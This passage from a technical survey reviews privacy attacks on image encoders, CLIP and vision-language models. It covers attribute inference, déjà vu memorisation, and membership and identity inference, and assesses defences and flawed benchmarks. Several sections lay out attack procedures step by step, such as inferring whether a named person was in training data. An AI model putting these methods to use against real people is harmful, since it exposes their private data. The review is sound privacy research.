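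Supervised models can also leak race, despite the 42.2% result. Song and Shmatikov also attacked a supervised gender classifier trained on UTKFace and identified race with 62.2% accuracy, compared with 42.5% from always guessing the most common race. Their network was much smaller than a ResNet-18, and they trained the attack differently. Some of the 28-point gap may also come from the contrastive models' extra training data. The evidence that contrastive models leak more is stronger than the evidence for how much more, since they also leaked more on photographs of places.

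### Leaks about people outside the training data

He and Zhang tested the attack on faces that neither model had trained on, so its success reveals nothing about the training data. Song and Shmatikov separated the two kinds of leak more clearly by training gender classifiers on faces of a single race. The attack on these models still identified race among four groups with 60.8% to 62.0% accuracy, almost the same as before. The models had learned general visual features that also distinguish races absent from their training data. Leaving someone's photograph out of the training set would therefore not protect them. The attack would probably score close to zero on Yeom and colleagues' measure, which counts only how much better an attack does on members of the training set than on non-members.

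In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) made a similar point about classifiers for census and hospital records. Imputation means filling in a missing value from the rest of the record and general statistics, without using the model. Jayaraman and Evans ranked Texas hospital patients by how likely each was to be Hispanic and checked the top 100 guesses. The columns show how many records from the same population the attacker already had.

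| Method | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation, no access to the model | 62% correct | 39% | 24% |
| Attack through the model's outputs | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| Attack using the model's internal values | 64% | 51% | 50% |

The model barely helped an attacker who already knew the population well, but it doubled the success of one who had only 50 records. The risk was the same for members and non-members, so differentially private training did not remove it. Jayaraman and Evans still count this as a privacy risk when the attacker knows little at the start. An attacker working from an embedding usually knows even less, because the vector may be all they have.

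Hospitals now share embeddings of scans instead of the scans, and they intend recipients to learn some information from the embeddings. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes what this permitted information already implies from what the embedding adds. In the paper's example, a hospital releases chest X-ray embeddings so that others can train detectors for a collapsed lung. A chest tube in the X-ray reveals that the patient has already had invasive treatment, which the hospital does not want to disclose.

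A typical test set had 285 images with a tube, of which 251 showed a collapsed lung (88%). Of the 3,563 images without a tube, 389 did (11%). Someone who knows only the diagnosis can therefore guess who has a tube, with an AUC of

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{0.88 - 0.11}{2} \approx 0.89$$

No change to the embeddings can prevent that guess. To measure what the embeddings leak beyond it, He, Li and colleagues compared only patients with the same diagnosis. Among these patients, an attack on embeddings from RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays, still detected tubes with an AUC of 0.870.

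*Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) found that a simple classifier could predict a patient's sex from the embeddings of five pretrained encoders with 68% to 95% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The encoders that made it easiest to link two scans of the same person were not always the ones that revealed sex most clearly, so testing for one risk is not a reliable test for the other. The attack in *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings* (2026) recovers descriptive tags and whole sentences about a picture from the embeddings of commercial models such as Gemini and Cohere, without reconstructing the picture or needing an attribute chosen in advance.

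### Removing attributes from embeddings

Talos, the defence that He and Zhang proposed, trains the encoder against a simulated attacker. A second network, the adversarial classifier, tries to predict the sensitive attribute from each embedding. Training alternates between improving this classifier and adjusting the encoder to lower

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Talos}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{C}$$

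where L_C is the adversarial classifier's loss. Because of the minus sign, the encoder improves when the classifier does worse. The factor λ sets how much this matters relative to the contrastive loss, and values of 2 or 3 usually worked best.

Talos lowered the accuracy of the attack on the UTKFace ResNet-18 from 70.1% to 60.2% and barely affected the model's accuracy on gender. The attacker still kept about two thirds of its advantage over always guessing the most common race. An older defence called Olympus reduced attribute inference further, but it retrained the whole model on the original images, which made membership inference easier. On one set of place photographs, a membership attack was right 63.1% of the time with Olympus and 51.3% with Talos.

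Talos's larger drawback is that every training image needs a label for the sensitive attribute. A company that wants to hide race would first have to record the race of everyone in its training images. Talos also protects only the attributes it is set up to hide. The single-race experiment shows how much this can leave unprotected, since the adversarial classifier can't learn to distinguish races from a training set that contains only one.

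Song and Shmatikov had already found a way around this kind of defence. Their attacker trains a separate model to recognise the attribute, then learns a transformation that maps the censored embeddings onto that model's embeddings. On UTKFace, this raised attack accuracy against a censored classifier from 53.3% to 59.4%. He and Zhang tested Talos against a weaker attacker, who retrains the ordinary attack on Talos's embeddings.

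A hospital that uses someone else's encoder cannot retrain it, but it can alter the embeddings before releasing them. LEACE, a standard method, adjusts them so that the average embedding is the same with and without the attribute. A linear classifier, which only adds up weighted coordinates, then learns nothing about the attribute from the data used to fit LEACE. A neural network can still recover the attribute. For example, if a coordinate is always −1 or 1 for people with a condition and always 0 for people without it, the two averages can both be 0, but the coordinate's absolute value separates the groups perfectly.

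He, Li and colleagues tested LEACE with four widely used encoders on 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. On average, it left 91.5% to 97.3% of the leak in place. On new images, a linear attacker did little better than chance, with an AUC of at most 0.554, but a small neural network reached at least 0.863.

The chest X-ray results could lead a hospital to conclude wrongly that LEACE had made its embeddings safe to release. After LEACE, an attacker who didn't know the diagnosis detected tubes with an AUC of 0.804, which is worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the AUC was still 0.771. LEACE also lowered the performance of a linear detector for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731, because it removed much of what the diagnosis and the tube have in common. A modified version that equalises the averages separately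 within each diagnosis leaked about as much (0.767) but kept the detector at 0.865.

### The déjà vu test

Attribute inference works equally well on images outside the training data. In *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* (SSL stands for self-supervised learning), Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023) looked for a leak that exists only because an image was in the training data. They tested whether the embedding of a background patch reveals the object elsewhere in the image. Unlike every membership attack described so far, this attack does not require the whole record.

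1. Divide ImageNet's training images into three separate sets, A, B and X. Train one encoder on A and another on B, in the same way.
2. Take an image from A for which ImageNet records where the objects are. Cut out the largest piece that contains no part of any marked object.
3. Compute the first encoder's embedding of this piece, and find the images in X with the most similar embeddings. Guess that the missing object belongs to the most common class among them.
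4. Repeat step 3 with the second encoder, which never trained on the image.

Training pulls the embeddings of crops from the same image together, so an overfitted encoder may place a patch of water close to a swan from the same image, even if nothing in the patch suggests a swan.

The second encoder is needed because backgrounds often indicate what object is in a photograph, and any competent encoder can associate a basketball court with a basketball. Meehan and colleagues illustrate the difference between this kind of inference and memorization with two photographs of dams. In one, the background piece includes some concrete, and both encoders match it with pictures of dams. In the other, the background piece shows only water. The second encoder matches it with things found in water, such as sea turtles and submarines, while the first matches it only with dams. Only the first encoder had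 trained on that photograph, so memorization is the likely explanation.

Suppose the test covers 100 images from A, with these results:

| | Second encoder right | Second encoder wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First encoder right | 20 | 16 |
| First encoder wrong | 5 | 59 |

The 20 images in the top left are cases of correlation. The 16 in the top right look memorised, but some of them will be lucky guesses. The 5 in the bottom left indicate roughly how many, because the second encoder had not memorised these images and can only have beaten the first by chance. The best estimate is therefore 16 − 5 = 11 memorised images, which matches the 11-point difference between the encoders' accuracies (36% and 25%).

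Meehan and colleagues focused on VICReg, which matches views of the same image and keeps the embeddings varied without comparing different images directly. After 1,000 epochs, the top-right share was above 15% and the bottom-left share stayed below 5%, so they concluded that VICReg had memorised at least 10% of its training set in this sense.

An attacker can also tell which guesses to trust, because nearly all of the most similar images then belong to one class. The most confident 1% of guesses were right almost 95% of the time, although ImageNet has 1,000 classes. Some of these successes will be due to correlation. The déjà vu score in the next table is the first encoder's accuracy minus the second's, each measured on that encoder's most confident 20% of guesses. The last column gives the accuracy of a linear classifier built on the embeddings.

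| Training method | Déjà vu score | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 8.0 | 59.4% |
| Supervised | 8.9 | 61.1% |
| SimCLR | 10.0 | 54.1% |
| DINO | 14.5 | 55.7% |
| Barlow Twins and VICReg | 30.5 to 33.2 | 54.4% to 55.2% |

Most of the self-supervised encoders memorised more than the supervised model, although they never trained on the class names to be predicted in the test. But the training method mattered more than the absence of labels. BYOL, which like VICReg does not directly compare different images, memorised the least and was the most useful of the self-supervised encoders. This does not fit the trade-off between privacy and usefulness that Sun and colleagues inferred from three versions of MoCo.

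Embeddings can also reveal details that the labels leave out. ImageNet has a single class for badgers, but for some training photographs of European and American badgers, the closest matches all showed the same species as the photograph. Meehan and colleagues also used an image generator to turn embeddings back into pictures, and recovered a recognisable black swan from a patch of water.

### What increases déjà vu memorisation

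Between 250 and 1,000 epochs, VICReg's score rose from under 10 to over 30. The usual check for overfitting, the gap between a linear classifier's accuracy on training and new images, changed by only a few points. Increasing the training set from 100,000 to 500,000 images more than halved that gap but left the score almost unchanged. A developer who relied on the gap would miss the problem in both cases, and so would a developer of a semi-supervised classifier.

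Larger networks memorised more. The weight that VICReg puts on matching views also had a strong effect. The recommended value gave nearly the highest memorisation score, and raising it reduced memorisation with little loss of accuracy. Retraining the encoder for classification lowered the score for about five epochs, after which it rose most of the way back to its earlier level.

Two conditions limit the threat to a deployed encoder. Meehan and colleagues took most of their measurements after the projection head, which developers normally discard. Without that head, VICReg's score was much lower, though they could still reconstruct some training images. The attacker also needs pixels from the training image, which Meehan and colleagues admit are harder to get than the opening words of a text. An attacker could plausibly get them when a person publishes a photograph with someone cropped out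 and the full version is in a training set. That attacker would need the labelled set X but not the second encoder, which only measures how much of the attack's success comes from memorization.

### A measure that needs no labels

Wang, Kaleem and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization*, object that the déjà vu test needs labelled images from the same distribution as the training data, which may not exist for an encoder trained on unlabelled pictures from the web. It also depends on cropping, which not every training method uses, and on each picture having one main object. Their own measure compares views instead. For an image x, it is

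$$m(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[d(g(x'), g(x''))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[d(f(x'), f(x''))\big]$$

Here x′ and x″ are random views of the image, d is the distance between their embeddings, f is an encoder trained on the image and g is one that was not. If the views of an odd-looking ship are 0.8 apart on average under g and 0.5 apart under f, the difference is 0.3. If the views of a clear sky are 0.1 apart under both, the difference is 0. Comparing f with g corrects for images whose views are close together even under an encoder that did not train on them, which EncoderMI does not do.

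Wang and colleagues trained the encoders f and g on 40,000 shared CIFAR-10 images, plus a separate 5,000 for each encoder. They rescaled the scores to lie between −1 and 1. For a masked autoencoder (MAE), the average score was 0.307 for images that only f had trained on and −0.312 for those that only g had. Shared images averaged about zero, as expected. Images that neither encoder had trained on averaged 0.100, which is harder to explain because nothing about them should favour f. A score of 0.3 may therefore overstate the effect of training.

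The next table compares the two measures on CIFAR-10. The déjà vu column gives the share of images that the test counts as memorised, which is a different quantity from Meehan and colleagues' score.

| Encoder | Wang and colleagues' measure | Déjà vu test | Accuracy of a linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.307 | 27.4% | 67.4% |
| DINO | 0.334 | 25.5% | 76.1% |
| VICReg | 0.334 | 25.2% | 76.5% |

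The measures rank MAE differently. Wang and colleagues suggest that predicting hidden patches from visible ones teaches MAE to connect a background with its object, which is the connection the déjà vu test measures. Their own measure may also understate memorisation in MAE, because MAE's training does not directly compare views. Consistent with this, a version of EncoderMI barely beat chance on masked encoders. The disagreement is only about two percentage points on the déjà vu test, where repeated runs varied by about one point.

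Wang and colleagues conclude that memorisation makes encoders more useful. The more accurate encoders in the table have higher scores, but three encoders are weak evidence. They also retrained encoders without the most memorised images, and accuracy on several tasks fell further than when they removed the same number of random images. For an ImageNet encoder, removing 20,000 memorised images lowered accuracy from 69.9% to 66.5%, while removing 20,000 random ones lowered it to 67.6%.

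Memorised images tend to be unusual, so this experiment may only show that unusual images are valuable to train on. It does not establish that the encoder has to remember them individually. In Wang and colleagues' training curves, accuracy levelled off after a few hundred epochs but the memorisation score kept rising, which suggests that some of the memorisation is unnecessary. Stopping training when accuracy levels off should reduce the leak while losing little performance.

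Differentially private training reduced accuracy far more. With ε = 8, it lowered MAE's score from 0.307 to 0.107, but accuracy fell from 69.4% to 33.7%.

### Testing released encoders

Both measures require a second encoder that did not train on the images in question. For a released encoder that trained on all of ImageNet, nobody can make a comparable one without holding back part of the data. Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently*, replaced the second encoder with a simpler model that predicts the object directly from the background. One version is an ordinary image classifier trained on 300,000 background pieces. The other runs an object detector on the background and combines what it finds:

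$$P(t \mid o_1, \dots, o_K) = P(t)\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{P(o_k \mid t)}{P(o_k)}$$

Here t is the missing object and o₁ to o_K are the items detected in the background. Suppose one image in 1,000 shows a microwave. If stoves appear in 20% of microwave backgrounds but only 1% of all backgrounds, detecting a stove multiplies the probability of a microwave by 20. If the tag "kitchen" appears in 30% of microwave backgrounds and 3% of all backgrounds, detecting it multiplies the probability by another 10, to 0.2. The formula treats the two clues as independent, so it overestimates the probability here, because stoves are usually in kitchens.

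On encoders trained on part of ImageNet, the cheaper test gave similar totals to the original one. Kokhlikyan and colleagues then applied it to the released versions of VICReg, Barlow Twins and DINO. All three had memorised some images, but less than the same methods did when trained on 300,000 images, and DINO had again memorised the least. Kokhlikyan and colleagues credit the larger training set. Meehan and colleagues had found almost no effect of size up to 500,000 images, so either the benefit begins above that or the released encoders differ in some other setting. (Kokhlikyan and colleagues also adapted their test to image-text models, for which Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Déjà Vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models*, had developed a version with two models.)

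The test is much less reliable for a single picture. Kokhlikyan and colleagues compared six ways of estimating what correlation alone would predict, including three different kinds of second encoder, and found that they agreed on only about 40% of individual images. Some of the disagreement probably comes from backgrounds that fit two labels almost equally well. If a stretch of water could surround either a duck or a swan, one model will predict "duck" and another "swan", and the picture of the swan will count as memorised under the first and as correlation under the second. Such errors partly cancel out in a total, so a developer can use the test to compare encoders, but a person cannot rely on it to find out whether an encoder has memorised their own photograph.

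## Attacks on models trained on image-text pairs

Pictures on the web usually come with text, such as a caption or the name of the person shown. A model trained on such pairs can connect a name with a face, and an attacker can test for that connection, which is not possible with an encoder trained on images alone. Membership is also harder to define, because each record contains both an image and its text.

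### CLIP's training and three meanings of membership

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder that produce embeddings in the same space, so cosine similarity can compare a picture with a sentence. OpenAI trained it on about 400 million pairs from the web. A batch of N pairs contains N correct combinations of image and caption and N(N − 1) incorrect ones. Training raises the similarity of the correct combinations and lowers that of the others. If u_i is the embedding of image i and v_j that of caption j, the loss for image i is

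$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(u_i,\,v_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(u_i,\,v_j)/\tau}}$$

This is SimCLR's loss with the caption in place of the second view. A second term does the same for matching each caption to its image. With τ at 0.01, small differences in similarity have a large effect on the loss. If an image has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.28 and 0.25 with two other captions, the loss is only 0.13.

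A trained CLIP model can also classify images. A user compares a picture with the texts "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" and takes the more similar text as the answer. An attacker can therefore get class probabilities from CLIP for classes they choose.

In a dataset of image-text pairs, a membership attack can test for an image, a caption or a pair. If CLIP was trained on a photograph of a politician with the caption "delegates arrive for talks", the photograph is a member, but the pair of that photograph and the politician's name is not. The caption may also appear many times with other pictures. The loss-based attack by Li, Gong and colleagues, described earlier, tests for a pair. The attacks below test for an image, for a name in a caption, or for any pair that shows a given person.

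### EncoderMI on CLIP

Liu, Jia and colleagues used their EncoderMI attack to test whether images were in CLIP's training data. The attack labels an image a member if the encoder gives altered copies of it similar embeddings. CLIP's training never compares two altered copies of an image, but they reasoned that it pulls the embeddings of all the copies towards that of the same caption, and so towards each other. They reused the attack classifiers they had trained on shadow encoders for small image sets.

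OpenAI has not published CLIP's training data, so Liu, Jia and colleagues had to guess which images were members. OpenAI had collected the image-text pairs using 500,000 popular keywords. The researchers searched Google and Flickr for 100 everyday words, such as "clock" and "bus", and presumed that 1,000 images from each site were members. To make non-members, they downloaded another 2,000 images from each site and joined them two at a time. The attack was 66% to 75% accurate, depending on the site and the attack classifier.

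Joining the pictures could by itself explain this result. One random crop of a joined picture may show mostly a clock and another mostly a bus, so their embeddings would differ even if the encoder had never trained on anything similar. EncoderMI treats that difference as a sign that the picture was not in the training data.

CLIP's training also probably does not explain the attack's accuracy. In the most accurate test, on Flickr images, the attack flagged 81.5% of the presumed members and about 32% of the joined pictures. Suppose it also flags 32% of ordinary pictures that CLIP did not train on. Even if it caught every real member, 73% of the presumed members would have to be real members. Flickr hosts billions of photographs, so CLIP's training set is unlikely to have included nearly three quarters of the results of a keyword search. Running the same test on an encoder known not to have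 trained on any of these images would show how much of the accuracy comes from the joining.

### Identity inference

In *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022) tested whether a person appeared in the training data, rather than whether a particular record did. Their attacker has the person's name and some photographs of them, which need not be the ones in the training data.

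1. Collect 1,000 candidate names, including the real one.
2. Insert each name into 21 phrases such as "a photo of …".
3. For each phrase and each photograph, find the name that CLIP considers the best match.
4. For each phrase, take the name that wins for the most photographs. If it is the real name for at least one phrase, conclude that the training data included this person with their name.

The attack needs black-box access but no shadow model. The 999 wrong names take the place of non-members, because a model that had never trained on the person's name and face should be no more likely to choose the right name than a wrong one. The wrong names must be plausible. If only one name on the list fitted the person's apparent sex and ethnic background, CLIP could choose it without having trained on the person. Hintersdorf and colleagues suggest using common names from a similar culture.

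They first attacked CLIP models that other researchers had trained on LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million image-text pairs. With 30 photographs per person, the attack identified at least 69% of the members and wrongly flagged nobody. But the test had 144 members and only eight non-members, because nearly every actor they looked up appeared in the captions. Zero errors in eight cases is compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 31%.

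Their second test was better controlled. They took a dataset of 2.8 million pairs whose captions contained no names, and used face recognition to look for celebrities in the images. They then added captioned photographs of 100 celebrities (the members) and left out another 100 from the same collection (the non-members). When each member appeared in 75 photographs, the attack identified over 95% of members and wrongly flagged fewer than 1.8% of non-members. With ten photographs of each member it identified about two thirds of them, and with a single photograph it identified 24.9% for one model.

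These models reached 14% to 21% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 63% to 73% for the ones trained on LAION-400M. The true-positive rates may therefore not hold for a more accurate model trained on far more data. The attack also misses anyone whose photographs were in the training data without their name.

### Querying with a name alone

Identity inference requires someone to send photographs of a person to a model whose owner they may not trust. Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2026) proposed an attack that needs only the person's name, in *Membership Inference for Contrastive Pre-training Models with Text-only PII Queries* (PII stands for personally identifiable information).

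1. Compute the text embedding t of the name.
2. Start with an image of random noise and adjust its pixels, step by step, to bring its embedding closer to t. Repeat this from 100 different starting images, with 1,000 steps each, and call the final embeddings v₁ to v_n.
3. Compute the average similarity S of these embeddings to the name, and their variability D² around their own average v̄:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{sim}(v_i, t), \qquad D^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert v_i - \bar{v} \rVert^2$$

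4. Do the same for 100 strings of gibberish, and train four anomaly detectors on the results. If enough of the detectors (three by default) find the name unusual, label it a member.

If CLIP learned a name together with a face, the search should have a definite target, so its runs should end close to the name and to each other. As a simplified example, embeddings can be drawn as arrows of length 1 on a page, with the name pointing at 0°. If two runs end at 20° and −20°, the similarity S is 0.94 and the variability D² is 0.12. If they end at 60° and −60°, S is 0.50 and D² is 0.75. For arrows of length 1, D² cannot exceed 1 − S², so high similarity forces low variability and the two measures are partly redundant.

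Step 2 needs gradients, so the attacker must have a copy of the model. The method also assumes that gibberish behaves like the name of someone who was not in the training data. That is doubtful, because such a person's first name and surname usually each appear in other captions that CLIP was trained on.

Cheng and colleagues built their test much as Hintersdorf and colleagues had, with 100 celebrities in the training data and 100 held out. They trained the models themselves because nobody can be sure who is missing from a public model's training data. The last column shows the accuracy when the attacker also compares the reconstructed images with one real photograph, without sending that photograph to the model.

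| Image encoder | Photographs per member | Accuracy, name only | Accuracy, name and one photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 91.7% | 95.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 75 | 90.3% | 95.5% |
| ResNet-50x4 (larger) | 1 | 93.6% | 95.4% |
| ResNet-50x4 (larger) | 75 | 94.6% | 95.6% |
| ViT-B/32 | 1 | 68.4% | 71.5% |
| ViT-B/32 | 75 | 69.5% | 71.9% |

The attack was far weaker on the vision transformer, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to better generalisation. The best-known CLIP models use vision transformers, so the bottom two rows are more relevant.

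Strangely, the number of photographs made almost no difference. On the vision transformer, the name-only attack identified 63.9% of members with one photograph and 63.7% with 75, although it had plenty of room to improve. In Hintersdorf and colleagues' experiment on the same type of vision transformer, going from one photograph to 75 raised the share of members identified from 25% to over 95%. If the signal came from learning a face, more photographs of that face should strengthen it. The two groups of names might differ in some other way, and with only 100 names in each, a chance difference could matter. Training a second model with the groups swapped would settle whether such a difference explains the result.

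Some of the other figures are also inconsistent. For the larger ResNet with one photograph per member, the reported precision and recall imply an accuracy of about 91% on groups of equal size, not 93.6%. The paper reports a time of about 0.6 seconds per name, which seems far too short for 100,000 gradient steps.

Even if its results are taken at face value, the attack would wrongly flag many non-members. On the ResNet-50 with one photograph per member, it flagged 98% of members and about 15% of the held-out celebrities. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 names were members, about one flag in 17 would be correct. In a separate test where one name in ten was a member, Cheng and colleagues report identifying 90% of members with a false-positive rate of 3.2%, so about three flags in four would be correct.

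### Déjà vu memorisation from captions

The déjà vu test for image encoders checks whether the background of an image reveals the object in it. Jayaraman and colleagues adapted it to image-text models by testing what a caption reveals about its image. Captions rarely mention everything in an image, so a model that can supply the missing details may have memorised the image.

The test uses two CLIP models, A and B, trained on separate random samples of the same data. For a caption from A's training data, each model finds the most similar images in a public collection, and an object detector lists what those images contain. For example, the original image for the caption "lunch in the garden" might show a table, a dog, a bottle, a bicycle and a hat. If A's matches contain four of these five objects and B's contain two, A's recall is 0.8 and B's is 0.4. B never trained on the image, so its recall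 measures how much can be guessed from the caption alone.

The main measure is the share of training pairs on which A has the higher recall, minus the share on which B does. Without memorisation it would be about zero. For models trained on 10 million pairs it was 9.2%, or 9.1% when based on precision instead. The gap narrowed as the training set grew from one million to 50 million pairs, but the difference between A and B varied widely across pairs. For the ten captions closest to a public image in A's embedding space, the average difference in precision or recall could exceed 0.3. An attacker could pick out these captions without knowing what the original images show.

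Training made up to 200 passes over the data, and stopping after 20 reduced memorisation without removing it. Hiding a random 30% of each caption's tokens during training worked better, lowering the recall measure from 9.2% to 3.8% while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 25.2% to 24.1%. Developers routinely vary the images during training but leave the captions fixed, and Jayaraman and colleagues think this leads the model to overfit the text.

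*Captured by Captions* (2025) criticises the test for counting only objects, since a model might also memorise how they are arranged. It also criticises the test for needing a public dataset that resembles the training data. The paper's own measure works directly on CLIP's embeddings. Reducing memorisation by that measure did not make the model less useful.

To test released CLIP models, Kokhlikyan and colleagues replaced model B with a language model that finds public images whose captions resemble the target caption. On a CLIP model trained on 40 million pairs, their test gave a precision gap of 0.07 and a recall gap of 0.06, compared with 0.06 for both in the two-model test. On a released model trained on 15 million pairs, both gaps were 0.07. Because the language model has never processed an image, CLIP could be better than it at guessing which objects occur together without having memorised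 anything. The close agreement between the two tests on the first model suggests that this effect is small.

### Chat models and sets of records

A chat model with vision, such as the open model LLaVA, passes an image through an encoder, often CLIP's, and then through a small network called a projector, which converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. Developers usually finish with instruction tuning, which trains the model on questions about images and their answers. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Vision-Language Models*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked this stage because its data is more likely to be private.

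One attack on LLaVA gave the model an image and a question, and measured how closely its reply resembled the answer in the dataset. The attack had an AUC of 0.567 on single records. Later tests used sets of records that were either all members or all non-members.

If the scores follow normal curves with equal spread, an AUC of 0.567 means that members score 0.24 standard deviations higher than non-members on average. Pooling independent records, as in dataset inference for image encoders, would raise the AUC to about 0.78 for sets of 20 and 0.95 for sets of 100.

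Hu and colleagues also used the temperature, a setting that many services let users change. A language model gives each possible next token a score z, and the temperature T controls how the scores become probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

A model trained on an answer tends to score that answer's tokens much higher than the alternatives, so its replies stay close to the answer at a low temperature and differ more from it at a high one. In the paper's illustration, raising the temperature cuts the correct token's lead in probability over the other tokens from 0.93 to 0.17 for a member, but only from 0.29 to 0.13 for a non-member.

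The versions of the attack differ in what the attacker needs. An attacker with a shadow model had an accuracy above 80% on sets of five records. An attacker with no shadow model but a set of known non-members had an AUC of 0.934 on sets of 20 reasoning questions. An attacker with only the records being tested could compare the model's replies at two temperatures, which gave an AUC of 0.790 for sets of 20 and 0.944 for sets of 100. A fourth version needs only images, and checks how similar the model's repeated descriptions of each image are.

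Hu and colleagues split one dataset at random into members and non-members, so a distribution shift cannot explain these results. But they also filled each set with random records. Scans from one patient resemble one another, so errors on them would not cancel out as well, and a set of 20 scans from one patient might reveal less than these figures suggest. An attacker who used recent images as known non-members, as the paper proposes, would also introduce a difference in date.

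### A single image, and what survives matching

Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Sample Black-Box Membership Inference Attack against Vision-Language Models*, tried to infer from one reply whether a single image was in the training data. Their attacker expects a model to describe its training images more accurately, so the attacker asks the chat model to describe the image and uses a separate CLIP model to measure how well the description fits. If the similarity is above the average for a set of known non-members, the attacker labels the image a member. The attack had an AUC of 0.821 on LLaVA-1.5, 0.736 on GPT-4 and 0.738 on Claude 3 Haiku.

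Hu and colleagues had tested a similar signal, the match between image and text, on LLaVA and another model, and found it useless. They suggested that modern chat models describe new images as well as familiar ones. The most likely reason for the disagreement is the test data. Li, Lu and colleagues used VL-MIA/Flickr and two larger versions of it. In VL-MIA/Flickr, the members are images from the training data of open models, and the non-members are Flickr photographs from after January 2024. The training data of GPT-4 and Claude is secret, so the members are only presumed to be in it.

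*OpenLVLM-MIA* (Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues, 2025) had already shown that this dataset has a severe distribution shift. The researchers trained a simple classifier to separate its members from its non-members using embeddings from DINOv2, an image encoder unrelated to the models under attack. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.949 without querying a chat model.

For a fairer test, they then trained their own version of LLaVA entirely on public data, so that they knew which images it had used. They chose 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members for each of three training stages. For the first two stages, the non-members came from a web collection of about the same date as the training data. For the third, instruction tuning, they came from an unused part of the instruction-tuning dataset. The table compares AUCs on the old test, mostly as Li, Lu and colleagues measured them, with AUCs on the instruction-tuning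 part of the new test. The last three rows show attacks that use the token probabilities of the model's description.

| What the attack examines | VL-MIA/Flickr | OpenLVLM-MIA |
|---|---|---|
| The image alone, through DINOv2 | 0.949 | 0.515 |
| Average probability of the tokens | 0.691 | 0.503 |
| Probability of the least likely 20% of tokens | 0.674 | 0.495 |
| How widely the model spreads probability over possible tokens | 0.723 | 0.518 |

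The target models differ slightly, but the attacks no longer succeed when there is no visible difference between the groups. Ten such attacks had AUCs between 0.407 and 0.527 across all three stages. The best attack identified 7.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%.

Miyamoto and colleagues describe all of these results as chance level, which is not quite right for the lowest ones. With 1,000 images in each group, an AUC of 0.407 is about seven standard errors below 0.5. That result comes from the projector stage, where DINOv2 could still separate the groups slightly (0.583), so some shift probably remains and could be hiding a weak leak. The researchers also removed duplicates only when the files were identical, so a resized copy of a training image could count as a non-member, which would make any attack look worse. The results from the instruction-tuning stage are the most reliable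 because it has neither a measurable shift nor a separate source of images.

The 2026 single-image attack's AUC of 0.821 is not evidence of a leak, because a classifier that ignores the chat model scores higher on the same images. The attack would need to be tested on the matched images, which nobody appears to have done. EncoderMI's result on CLIP has the same weakness.

The results from matched groups are Jayaraman and colleagues' déjà vu gaps, identity inference on the models with added celebrities, and the attacks on sets of instruction-tuning records. The name-only attack also used one pool of celebrities, but its results did not depend on the number of photographs, so its signal remains unexplained. In most of these tests, the attacker had the caption, name or answer that accompanied the image in training. That may be why Hu and colleagues found a faint signal in single records, while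 the attacks on OpenLVLM-MIA, which used only the image, found none.

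## Membership inference on pretrained language models

Language models meet most of the assumptions of membership attacks that image encoders violate. They return a probability for every possible next token, the actual next token in the text serves as the label, and each document has its own loss. Membership attacks on language models are still much weaker than attacks on image classifiers. Training shadow models usually takes too much compute, non-member documents comparable to the training data are hard to find, and a document seen once among billions of others has little effect on the model.

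### Next-token loss and five cheap attacks

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. If a document x consists of tokens x₁ to x_T, its loss is

$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A language model's loss on a document is a classifier's cross-entropy averaged over the document's tokens, where the classes are the vocabulary and the label is the actual next token. To compute it, an attacker needs the document and the model's token probabilities, but many commercial services withhold or restrict those probabilities.

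Five common attacks use this loss without training anything.

1. The loss attack labels a document a member if its loss is low.
2. The compression attack divides the loss by the size of the text after compression with zlib, a standard program. Repetitive text has a low loss under any model, but it also compresses well, so the division corrects for it.
3. The neighbourhood attack replaces a few words to make similar texts, and measures how far the document's loss lies below their average loss.
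4. The least-likely-token attack, called Min-K%, averages the loss over only the k% of tokens that the model found least likely, often 20%.
5. The comparison attack subtracts the document's loss under a second language model. Here the attacker uses an existing model, so it is a cheap substitute for a shadow model.

Suppose a five-token sentence contains a rare surname. A model that was not trained on the sentence gives its tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.02, 0.8 and 0.6, and a model trained on it gives the surname 0.2 instead of 0.02. The average loss falls from 1.09 to 0.63. The Min-20% score, which here is the loss on the surname alone, falls from 3.91 to 1.61.

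### Near-chance results on the Pile

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, ran all five attacks on Pythia models with between 160 million and 12 billion parameters. Pythia is a family of open models trained on the Pile, a public text collection. The Pile's official test set comes from the same sources as its training set, so members and non-members came from the same distribution. The table gives the AUC against the 12-billion-parameter model. The second column gives the average share of seven-word sequences in the non-members that also occur in the training data.

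| Source | Overlap | Loss | Compression | Neighbourhood | Min-K% | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 32.5% | 0.516 | 0.524 | 0.520 | 0.517 | 0.579 |
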